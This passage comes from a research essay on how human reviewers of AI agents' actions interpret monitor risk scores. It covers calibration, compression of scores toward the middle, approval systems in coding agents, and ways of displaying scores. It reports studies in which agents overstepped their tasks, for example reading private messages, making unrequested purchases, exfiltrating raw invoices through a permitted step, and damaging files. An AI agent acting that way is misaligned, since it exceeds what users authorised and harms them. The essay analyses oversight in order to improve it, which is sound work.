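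| Block everything | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 990 |

Even the reviewer who believes the scores misses four harms, because catching them would mean blocking too many harmless actions. The reviewer with an anchor of one half misses only one harm, but costs the company more than twice as much as having no reviewer. These figures leave out fatigue, which could make someone who raises 491 false alarms less careful.

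*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a rule for acting on predictions beats never acting only if the rate of positive cases among those it selects is above the threshold. It beats always acting only if the rate among the rest is below the threshold. Of the 500 actions that the strict reviewer blocks, 1.8% are harmful, which is well under the 5% threshold, so this reviewer is worse than no review. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a reviewer is using the scores well. The lenient reviewer passes, since 60% of the blocked actions and 0.7% of the allowed ones are harmful, but still misses nearly twice as many harms as the reviewer who doesn't compress.

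The large number of false alarms also depends on the reviewer seeing every action. If the monitor flags only the 50 actions that score 0.04 or more and the rest go ahead automatically, the strict reviewer blocks all 50, raising 43 false alarms and leaving three harms missed. The total loss is 100, slightly worse than the 95 of a reviewer who believes the scores. The lenient reviewer's total stays at 135, because the actions they wrongly allow are all flagged. Compression toward a low base rate may therefore be the more serious problem for a company that already filters actions by score.

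With a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer with an anchor of one half would block the same five actions as the reviewer who believes the scores, while the one with an anchor of 0.01 would block none.

### Order and level

Compression by a constant *b* changes the level of judgments but not their order, so both compressed reviewers still rank the 1,000 actions correctly. If they had to choose the 25 riskiest for a closer look, they would choose the same 25 as a reviewer who believed every score. The area under the curve, which measures how well judgments rank cases, would be the same for all three.

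The calibration slope does detect the compression. It measures how steeply the actual log odds of harm rise with the log odds of the judgments. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too moderate, which *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* describes as "too close to the event fraction". Both of our compressed reviewers would have a slope of 2. The intercept of the same line would show which anchor they used, because it would be 0 for an anchor of one half and 4.6 for an anchor of 0.01. With enough cases whose outcomes are known, a company could estimate both numbers and use them to undo the compression.

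Random error is harder to repair because it changes the order. Suppose a reviewer judges two actions, one scored 0.20 and the other 0.04, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds. A reviewer who doesn't compress will rank the safer action as riskier about 10% of the time. If the reviewer compresses with *b* = 0.5 and the errors enter afterward, as slips in reporting would, this happens about 26% of the time, because compression halves the distance between the two judgments. If the errors enter before the compression, they shrink too, and the figure stays at 10%.

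Differences between reviewers also distort the ranking when a company combines their judgments. A reviewer who compresses toward one half would rate an action scored 0.04 at 0.17, while a colleague who believed the scores would rate an action scored 0.10 at 0.10. Each ranks their own cases correctly, but the combined list ranks the safer action as riskier. A pull toward the middle that everyone shared equally would preserve the order, so it could not explain why people in the lie-detection experiment ranked the accounts less well than the accurate detector did.

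How much the level of the risk scores matters depends on how a company uses them. If reviewers have time to investigate only the 25 highest-scored actions, only the order matters. If they must decide whether each action exceeds a fixed risk threshold, scores in the correct order but at the wrong level can add actions below the threshold to the queue or leave out actions above it.

### Compressed ratings as training labels

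Companies may use reviewers' judgments to train the next monitor. A label can be a yes or no, or a probability, which researchers call a soft label. Each soft label carries more information. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected 6,200 of them for 1,000 photographs. Models trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on an earlier set. The earlier set had needed about 8.5 times as many annotators because each person gave only one answer per image.

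The drawback is that a model can learn the annotators' caution along with their knowledge. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on human soft labels mirror human uncertainty. The researchers present this as an advantage, and it is one when people have good reason to be unsure. But the image classifier in the first section also learned from human probability judgments, and it was less confident than its accuracy warranted.

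The effect could compound if a new monitor learns to reproduce the ratings of reviewers with *b* = 0.5 and an anchor of one half. The monitor would give an action that deserves 0.99 a score of 0.91, and a reviewer who compresses that score again would judge the risk to be 0.76. Across the queue of 1,000 actions, these reviewers' ratings would add up to 62 expected harms, when there are only 10. With an anchor of 0.01, the total would be about seven.

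Compressed labels can still be better than yes-or-no labels, because they preserve the order of the cases. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) trained classifiers on soft labels with several kinds of error, including a bias toward one half, and found that soft labels beat yes-or-no labels in most settings. Random error was more of a problem. In a simple simulation, they compared perfect yes-or-no labels with soft labels that had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The soft labels were better in small samples, but the yes-or-no labels overtook them at about 50 cases, and in larger samples their advantage was greatest when one class was rare. Harmful actions are presumably rare too, so a company with many confirmed outcomes may do better to train on those than on its reviewers' probabilities, though it will rarely have outcomes for the actions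 that reviewers blocked.

Turning compressed judgments into yes-or-no labels doesn't necessarily help. If a company treated every block in the queue as a label of "harmful", the strict reviewer would supply 491 wrong labels. Asking reviewers instead whether each action was more likely harmful than not would remove this error if their judgments were pulled toward one half, but not if they were pulled toward 0.01.

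### Compressed ratings as an audit

The same ratings can mislead a company that uses them to check the monitor. The monitor in the queue is perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.01. It would appear to understate the risk sixfold when compared with ratings from reviewers with an anchor of one half, which average 0.062, and to overstate it by about 40% when compared with ratings from reviewers with an anchor of 0.01. Adjusting the monitor to match either group would make its calibration worse.

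Some common checks would miss the compression. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favor their own answers when they grade, used rank correlation to compare the models' grades with human ones. This was reasonable, since the grades were on an ordered scale with no fixed distance between steps. But a rank correlation stays the same if one side squeezes all its grades toward the middle, so a high correlation between a monitor and its reviewers doesn't show whether their scores are at the same level.

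Comparing the scores themselves is better, but an average difference can also hide compression. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compared two AI models' bias grades for the same answers and found small differences, spread fairly evenly around zero. Small differences leave little room for compression. Large differences with an even spread would not rule it out, because a rater who compresses grades low cases too high and high cases too low, and the two errors can cancel in the average. Plotting the differences against known outcomes, or against scores whose calibration the company has already checked, would reveal this pattern.

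## How people review the actions of AI agents

Most people who approve the actions of AI agents probably never see a risk score. They typically see a command or a short description and decide whether to allow it. Companies do rate the risk of actions, but mostly to decide which ones to show a person. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 and estimates the risk at 70% is therefore still largely hypothetical, and studies of agent oversight offer only indirect evidence on whether reviewers pull risk scores toward the middle.

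### What still reaches a person

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in the project and run local commands. It must request approval for anything else, such as most network use. Until April 2026, users could answer these requests themselves or remove the restrictions. OpenAI then released Auto-review, in which a second AI agent answers the requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this second agent considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects of the action.

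According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewing agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a post on an outside blog, lists four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. These levels are not probabilities of harm, since deleting a database could count as high-risk even when the user has asked for it and nothing is wrong.

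Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot from OpenAI's use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, users would have had to review all 720 requests.

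Some requests bypass the reviewing agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex still asks the user directly before it operates other apps on their computer. Codex also stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewing agent checks it again and may still refuse.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar system called auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Claude can freely read and search files, which is the first tier, and edit files inside the project folder, which is the second. A classifier checks everything else, first with a quick filter that leans toward blocking and then, if the filter flags the action, with a slower review. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, decisions go back to the user. Auto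 mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Cursor, another coding tool, estimates risk and asks the user only when it is above a threshold, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems.

An action that filters like these send to a person for review is more likely than most to be bad, but it is often still harmless. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' sessions and 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose that one action in 1,000 goes beyond what the user wanted and the rest are harmless. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 400 harmless ones, so a person who reviewed every block would be right to allow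 about five in six.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex. But people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same judgment.

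Anthropic ran a more informative test, with a known danger. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so they would have added little as a second check. They may have been careless because none of their own projects were at risk, and Anthropic published the result in support of its new default. But the 86% who approved the command saw no risk score, so a tendency to pull scores toward the middle cannot explain their mistakes.

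Some prompts leave out the information that matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The final request, to send report.csv to the auditor, looks harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and varied how much of the background they saw:

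| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Participants' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had more information. Stated confidence is close to a measure of belief, but the prompts contained no risk score, so the study couldn't test whether beliefs follow one.

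Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreaches, which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

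The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second, though the gap with the second group was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple tests. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach that came back to them for a decision, including 24 of 56 actions they had said before the task that the assistant should never take. The 67% covers only cases that people had chosen to decide one at a time, so it does not prove that writing rules made them more permissive.

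The first two groups roughly test whether people treat a request for approval as a warning. Overreach made up seven of the 18 prompts in the first group but seven of the ten in the second, because the model had already let harmless actions through. Someone who understood this should have been more suspicious of each prompt in the second group. Yet participants there approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group. The groups were small and the experiment had a different purpose, so this is only weak evidence that people fail to grow more suspicious when harmless actions have been filtered out.

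Software practitioners admit to some of the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so they appear to pay more attention to requests they consider risky. These answers are self-reported, and actual behavior may be worse.

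Public reports of failures suggest that many users make no decision about an agent's individual actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent run without approval prompts. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. These counts cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely report a harmful action they stopped.

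### Fatigue and disagreement about risk

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but part of it could come from careless testers getting through more prompts, since Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue could make a system with more oversight less safe. An automated guard scores 125 actions and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

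$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr)$$

where ℓ is the number of actions sent to the reviewer so far and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each action, and by the 65th catches only 20%. If the guard sends all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the 64% with the highest scores, 42% get through. Some dangerous actions then skip review, but harmless ones use up less of the reviewer's attention.

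Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Anthropic's figures suggest the curve starts much too high, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers catch 17% when fresh and 5% when tired, sending them fewer prompts can raise the catch rate by at most 12 percentage points. Better prompts might achieve more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding the background cut approvals of malicious requests by more than 20 percentage points, although half of the requests were malicious and the volunteers had only 12 to judge.

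People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) label the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Because language models played all three roles, the result is weak evidence about how much human experts would disagree.

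In Yan's study, 88% of the participants who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan had classed as overreach because nobody had asked for it. They may have noticed this and welcomed the call anyway. In any test of compression, the reviewer and the monitor may likewise be judging different things. If the monitor estimates a 97% chance that an action is unauthorized and the reviewer estimates a 70% chance that it will do damage, both can be correct.

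### Why approval rates cannot reveal compression

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that varies a risk score on an agent's actions and measures how the reviewer's belief changes. Companies' approval rates cannot fill this gap, because very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Take the queue of 1,000 actions from the previous section, ten of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harms stopped |
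|---|---|---|
| Believes every score and treats a missed harm as 19 times as bad as a needless block | 97.5% | 6 |
| Compresses scores (*b* = 0.5, anchor of 0.01) but treats a missed harm as 32 times as bad | 97.5% | 6 |
| Ignores the scores and refuses one action in 40 at random | 97.5% | 0.25 on average |

The second reviewer perceives a score of 0.10 as 0.032 and a score of 0.04 as 0.020. With a threshold of 0.03, this reviewer blocks the same 25 actions as the first. The third reviewer could be tired or clicking out of habit. Trust in the agent also raises the approval rate, whether or not the agent deserves it. The rise from 93% to 97% among Claude Code's users could mean that they became less careful, that Claude made fewer risky requests, or both.

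Planting a known danger, as Anthropic did, would identify the third reviewer. To tell the first two apart, researchers would have to stage actions and ask reviewers for the probability of harm before and after showing them a calibrated score. Harmful actions would have to be rare, as in real work. Asking for a probability makes people think about actions they would otherwise approve without thinking, so a comparison group that only approves or blocks would show how much the question changes behavior.

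### How far results from other fields carry over

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from people who read X-rays, check facts or judge whether someone is lying. The direction of those results is more likely to carry over to reviews of AI actions than their size is. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a calibrated score of 0.97 means that the evidence favors harm by about 32,000 to 1. A reviewer who used the radiologists' weights and had no view of their own would put the risk at only 3%, which is hard to believe of someone who has just read 0.97. In the radiology experiment, where the conditions were far more common, the AI's evidence for a condition was never stronger than roughly 100 to 1, so the estimated weights probably don't hold for evidence as strong as 32,000 to 1.

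Reviewers also decide quickly. In Yan's study, the people who handled every prompt spent an average of under eight seconds on each. Deciding quickly doesn't necessarily make them defer to a score, since the fact-checkers trusted their own evidence too much even when they searched less.

The technical content of agents' actions could make reviewers either more or less likely to overrule the monitor. Reviewers who know they can't interpret a script have little reason to overrule it, but people may not realize how little they understand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of those interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent.

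Unlike the fact-checkers, reviewers often never learn the right answer, and they may not learn it even if they approve the action. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, 10% of users noticed the damage only later and 8% remained unaware of it. Without seeing outcomes, a reviewer who starts out distrusting a good monitor has little chance to learn otherwise.

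Lie detection is probably the weakest comparison, since reviewers may not give software the benefit of the doubt. They have a different reason to lean toward approval, because blocking an agent delays their own work. It is therefore plausible that they respond too little to high risk scores, but there is currently much better evidence that they approve dangerous actions because they don't look closely or can't see what an action will do.

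### The legal duty of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. This requirement depends on what a system is for, so it may not cover an ordinary coding agent. Overseers must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. The article has no matching provision about responding too little.

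When a reviewer checks a flagged action, a warning about over-reliance on AI is ambiguous because it could refer to the agent or the monitor. A reviewer who approves an action that a good monitor gave a risk score of 0.97 may be relying too much on the agent and too little on the monitor. Telling this reviewer to be more skeptical of AI could make them discount the monitor even further. The framework that Gaube and colleagues propose covers both errors. In its most demanding form of effective oversight, people correct an AI system's mistakes but trust it where it works well, and people and the system do better together than either would alone.

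## Which ways of showing the score help

A company could show its reviewers a monitor's risk score of 0.97 as "97%", a red light, "very likely harmful" or even "99.9%". Changing the display is cheaper than retraining reviewers, and it leaves the final decision with them. Whether it helps depends on why reviewers pull the score toward the middle. A reviewer who misreads 97% may need a different number, but a clearer number will do little for one who reads it correctly and still prefers their own impression.

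### Stretching the score

If people discount a score, a designer can inflate it in advance. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first modeled how people use advice and then showed new participants advice that was more confident than its accuracy justified. Participants chose between two answers in each of four tasks: which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and how much someone earned, given details such as age and education. They marked their answer on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then move their own mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. Before it was inflated, it was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

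In about half of the cases, people left their answer almost unchanged after seeing the advice. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move and another to predict how far. They then searched for the distortion of the advice that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. If *A* is the log odds of the original advice, participants saw advice with log odds of

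$$\text{sign}(A)\,\bigl(\alpha\,|A| + \beta\bigr)$$

Here α stretches the advice, and β adds a fixed push away from 50%. With β = 1, for example, no advice appears between 27% and 73%. If α = 1.5 and β = 1 (illustrative values), a score of 0.70 appears as 0.91, and a score of 0.97 as 0.998. The best-fitting version had a large jump at 50%, which suggested to the researchers that people get little from advice below a certain confidence.

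If a reviewer's only fault is a low score weight *b*, the right correction is α = 1/*b* with no extra push. When the base rate is 50%, a reviewer with the fact-checkers' weight of 0.8 should see 0.987 instead of 0.97. A reviewer with the radiologists' weight of 0.26 would need to see about 0.999998, which almost any screen would round to 100%. Stretching can therefore correct mild compression of a high score, but it is impractical when the compression is severe.

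In the test, about 50 new American participants did each task, and half of them saw the stretched advice. The stretched advice improved final accuracy and confidence in nearly every task. The researchers then tested the same formula on British participants, using the painting and city tasks. Those who saw the stretched advice were more accurate than those who saw the original by 8.5 percentage points on paintings, 1.7 points on cities and 5.2 points overall. The accuracy gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

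The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. This makes sense because stretching pushes people toward the advice whether or not it is correct. In all four tasks, the advice was also better than people's unaided judgment, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who know more than the monitor.

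The formula also assumes a decision threshold of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.05, as in the earlier queue of 1,000 actions, the illustrative formula would show an action scored 0.20 as 0.044, and a reviewer who trusted the display would allow it. For oversight, a designer would have to push scores away from the decision threshold instead of away from 0.5.

### Correcting for the way people perceive probabilities

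A more targeted version of the same idea starts from a known distortion. Prospect theory, a model of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, includes a curve for how people weigh probabilities:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues inverted this curve using γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. With that value, people treat a stated 97% as about 90% and a stated 3% as about 8%. To get people to act on a 90% chance, a display should therefore show 97%.

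The researchers tested the correction on rain forecasts and loans. In the rain task, 150 people saw the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people first rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person saw one of five displays: a neural network's raw scores, calibrated scores, corrected versions of each, or a control in which the outcomes were unrelated to the scores.

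Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions, even though it cut the model's average calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 in the rain task. Calibrated scores with the correction produced the highest correlation between predictions and actions in both tasks. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except with corrected raw scores in the loan task. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the four displays with real outcomes.

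This is the most direct test of undoing probability distortion, but it does not show that the correction reduces compression. A higher correlation need not mean less compression, because random variation in people's answers matters less when the scores are more spread out, and that alone can raise the correlation. People in the control saw similar numbers but followed them less, which partly addresses this problem. The control can't show that this particular curve works better than any other way of stretching the scores. Nizri and colleagues also did not report whether people's decisions became more accurate.

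The correction is least reliable for the scores that matter most here. The curve has no simple exact inverse, so the researchers used an approximation that is off by about one percentage point on average but overshoots near the top. It turns a true 0.90 into 0.998, when the exact inverse is about 0.97, and it turns 0.95 into slightly more than 1, which is not a valid probability. At the low end, even an exact inverse would show a true risk of 8% as 3%. If the threshold is 5%, a reviewer who reads numbers accurately would then allow an action they should block.

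### Honesty and what people learn

Both methods show people a number that the designer knows is wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered advice can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that designers should consider how people use advice.

People may also learn to discount inflated scores. The slider experiments gave them little chance to, because they never learned whether individual answers were right. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking data to calculate what would happen if people did learn. A designer who assumed that people would always respond to a given number in the same way would show 1 for every statement with a true score of at least 0.75 and 0 for every statement at or below 0.32. This designer would expect 74.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% from showing the true scores. Once people worked out what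 the inflated scores meant, accuracy would be 73.3%. A displayed 1 would then mean only "0.75 or higher", so people could no longer tell 0.76 from 0.99.

In this calculation, a gain of 1.2 points becomes a loss of only 0.2 once reviewers learn that the scores are inflated, so the accuracy argument against inflation is fairly weak. The stronger objection is that inflation works only while reviewers are misinformed. Reviewers of AI agents might stay misinformed for longer than fact-checkers, since they rarely find out whether a blocked action would have done harm. Inflation also misleads any reviewer who already weights the score properly, and the radiology studies found large differences between individuals.

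*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage misplaced confidence can do. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before and after getting advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. Each piece of advice came with a phrase expressing high, moderate or low confidence. In eight puzzles, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. In seven, it was the other way around.

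Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 2 points when it didn't. People whose first answer was right were much more likely to switch to wrong advice when it sounded confident (odds of 0.46) than when it sounded hesitant (odds of 0.14). When right advice sounded hesitant, people whose first answer was wrong were about six times as likely to reject it as to accept it.

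These results are consistent with the gains from stretching. A stretched score keeps the order of the cases, so advice that is more likely to be right still looks more confident. Fregosi and colleagues reversed that order in the mismatched puzzles, which is a much worse fault. Their experiment is better evidence of how strongly people respond to expressed confidence. It also suggests that a monitor that gives high scores to the wrong actions can do harm that reviewers are unlikely to undo, and stretching its scores would make it more dangerous.

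People also rated the two kinds of advice similarly useful, at 2.21 and 2.09 on a four-point scale, despite the large difference in accuracy, so a company can't rely on reviewers' opinions of a display to find out whether it works.

### Showing only which side of a line the score is on

A designer can avoid false numbers by coarsening the score, which means replacing the exact number with a few categories, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%". In *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025), Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed real loan applications and earned ten cents for each one they correctly approved or refused, so they should have approved anyone with a better than even chance of repaying on time.

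The AI had learned from about 300,000 past applications and had access to everything the specialists saw, including income, time in the current job and three credit scores. Every specialist used all five displays in random order, with ten applications for each:

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
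| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with the 50% line than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. The 4-point gain is real but imprecise, with a margin of error from under 1 point to about 7. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact score, or around three seconds sooner per application. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82% of the time. Even with the best display, the specialists achieved less than half of the available gain in accuracy.

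Removing information can help when people combine it badly. Suppose a specialist averages their own estimate with the AI's, even though the AI's score already reflects everything they know. Three applicants have scores of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, and the specialist should approve all three. If these are typical of scores above the line, "above 50%" means 0.80 on average. The table shows what happens when the specialist's own estimate is 30% or 10%:

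| AI's score | Own estimate 30%, exact score | Own estimate 30%, "above 50%" | Own estimate 10%, exact score | Own estimate 10%, "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 48%, refuse | 55%, approve | 38%, refuse | 45%, refuse |
| 0.80 | 55%, approve | 55%, approve | 45%, refuse | 45%, refuse |
| 0.95 | 63%, approve | 55%, approve | 53%, approve | 45%, refuse |

The specialist with the milder doubt now approves the first applicant, because the message groups a weak recommendation with stronger ones. But the specialist with the stronger doubt now refuses the third applicant, whom they would have approved after seeing the exact score. Coarsening the score helps overall if cases like the first applicant's outnumber cases like the third's. In the experiment, specialists tended to follow the message when they put the chance of repayment between about 40% and 90%, and to overrule it otherwise.

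The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the message worked as a recommendation, since it began with "Yes" or "No". People who partly follow recommendations would do best with the 50% line, because it is the only one of the three that gives the right recommendation for every score. Either way, the position of the line matters a lot, since lines at 30% and 70% were no better than having no AI.

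When they could choose, many specialists asked for something else: 69 wanted the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI at all. Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated how each person responded to each display. From these estimates, they predicted that giving everyone the line that suited them best would add another 2.5 points, but they did not test this.

### Where to put the line

Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the line at the score where someone who knew only the score would change their decision. That score was 50% in the loan experiment. For a reviewer who should block any action with a risk above 5%, it is 5%, and a line at 50% would hide most of what they need to know.

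Even the recommended line can fail if reviewers compress the information in the message. In the earlier queue of 1,000 actions, 24% of the 25 actions with scores above 0.05 are harmful, compared with about 0.4% of the other 975. We measure losses in needless blocks and suppose that reviewers know these two percentages and compress them as they did the exact scores, with *b* = 0.5.

A reviewer who pulls scores toward 1% reads 24% as 5.3%, which is just over the threshold, and blocks all 25 actions. The total cost falls from 135 with exact scores to 95, the same as for a reviewer who believes every score. A reviewer who pulls scores toward 50% reads 0.4% as 6% and blocks everything, so the cost rises from 510 to 990. Putting a single dividing line between 0.4% and 0.5%, far below the threshold, works best for this second reviewer and lowers the cost to 280. A company that doesn't know which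 way its reviewers err could greatly increase the cost by simplifying the display.

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a general condition for when coarsening can fully correct a biased reader. The categories must be "safe", meaning the reader acts correctly on each one despite the bias, and "lossless", meaning they keep everything that matters for the decision. The line at 0.05 is lossless for reviewers who have no evidence of their own, but it is safe only for the first of the two. Braghieri also shows that biased reading is hardest to correct in the decisions where information would be most valuable to an unbiased reader.

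### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

The loan specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI used, which is the best case for coarsening. A reviewer of AI agents may have such information. In the earlier example, the user's memory of asking for a deletion lowered the risk from 97% to 70%. If the score had been 0.75, the same memory would have lowered the risk to 18%. A reviewer who should block anything above 50% should therefore block the action in the first case and allow it in the second, but can't distinguish the two cases if the display shows only "above 50%".

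This probably explains much of the difference between the loan experiment and the fact-checking experiment, where people could look things up and the AI could not. Agarwal and colleagues found that a three-category display did about as well as exact scores (72.5% accuracy against 72.3%). They also used their data to work out which display would make people agree with the AI most often. It was a single cutoff at about 0.52, much like the one that worked for the loan specialists. But exact scores were best for making people correct. So the same fact-checkers would benefit from a different display if the AI already had all the information they had.

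Reviewers also have to decide whether to look closely at a case. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a person who must spend resources to open a review. The best way to group scores into categories then depends on when that person starts or stops reviewing, and one category can include scores from both sides of the threshold for immediate action. If that threshold is 0.05, for instance, a label such as "check this one" might cover scores from 0.03 to 0.10, because a closer look is most likely to change the decision in that range. The label would give less detail about the risk in order to direct the reviewer's attention.

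### Words, pictures and frequencies

Scores are often coarsened into words, but the words themselves pull readers' estimates toward the middle. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed phrases for probabilities, such as "very likely" for anything above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took these phrases to be less extreme than the panel intended, and that printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their readings closer to what the panel meant. A reviewer who sees "very likely harmful" may likewise start from a figure well below the monitor's 0.97, before giving any weight to their own view. Adding the number, as in "very likely harmful (97%)", at least shows them what the phrase stands for.

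People can interpret numbers differently too. Fregosi and colleagues used words in their puzzle experiment partly because earlier studies had disagreed about whether 75% confidence counts as high or medium. A company can show reviewers which phrase goes with each number by displaying both, but the phrases still have to suit its thresholds. For example, if reviewers should block everything above 5%, "low risk" is a bad label for a score of 0.20.

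There is less evidence for pictures. *A Balancing Act*, an unpublished draft by Echeverry, describes an online survey based on Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. Each of 225 people read about one call to a child-protection hotline and saw the same risk score, 57.5 out of 100. The score appeared either on a speedometer-style gauge or as an icon array, a grid in which the share of colored figures represents the risk. Both came in versions with a percentage and versions with a verbal label.

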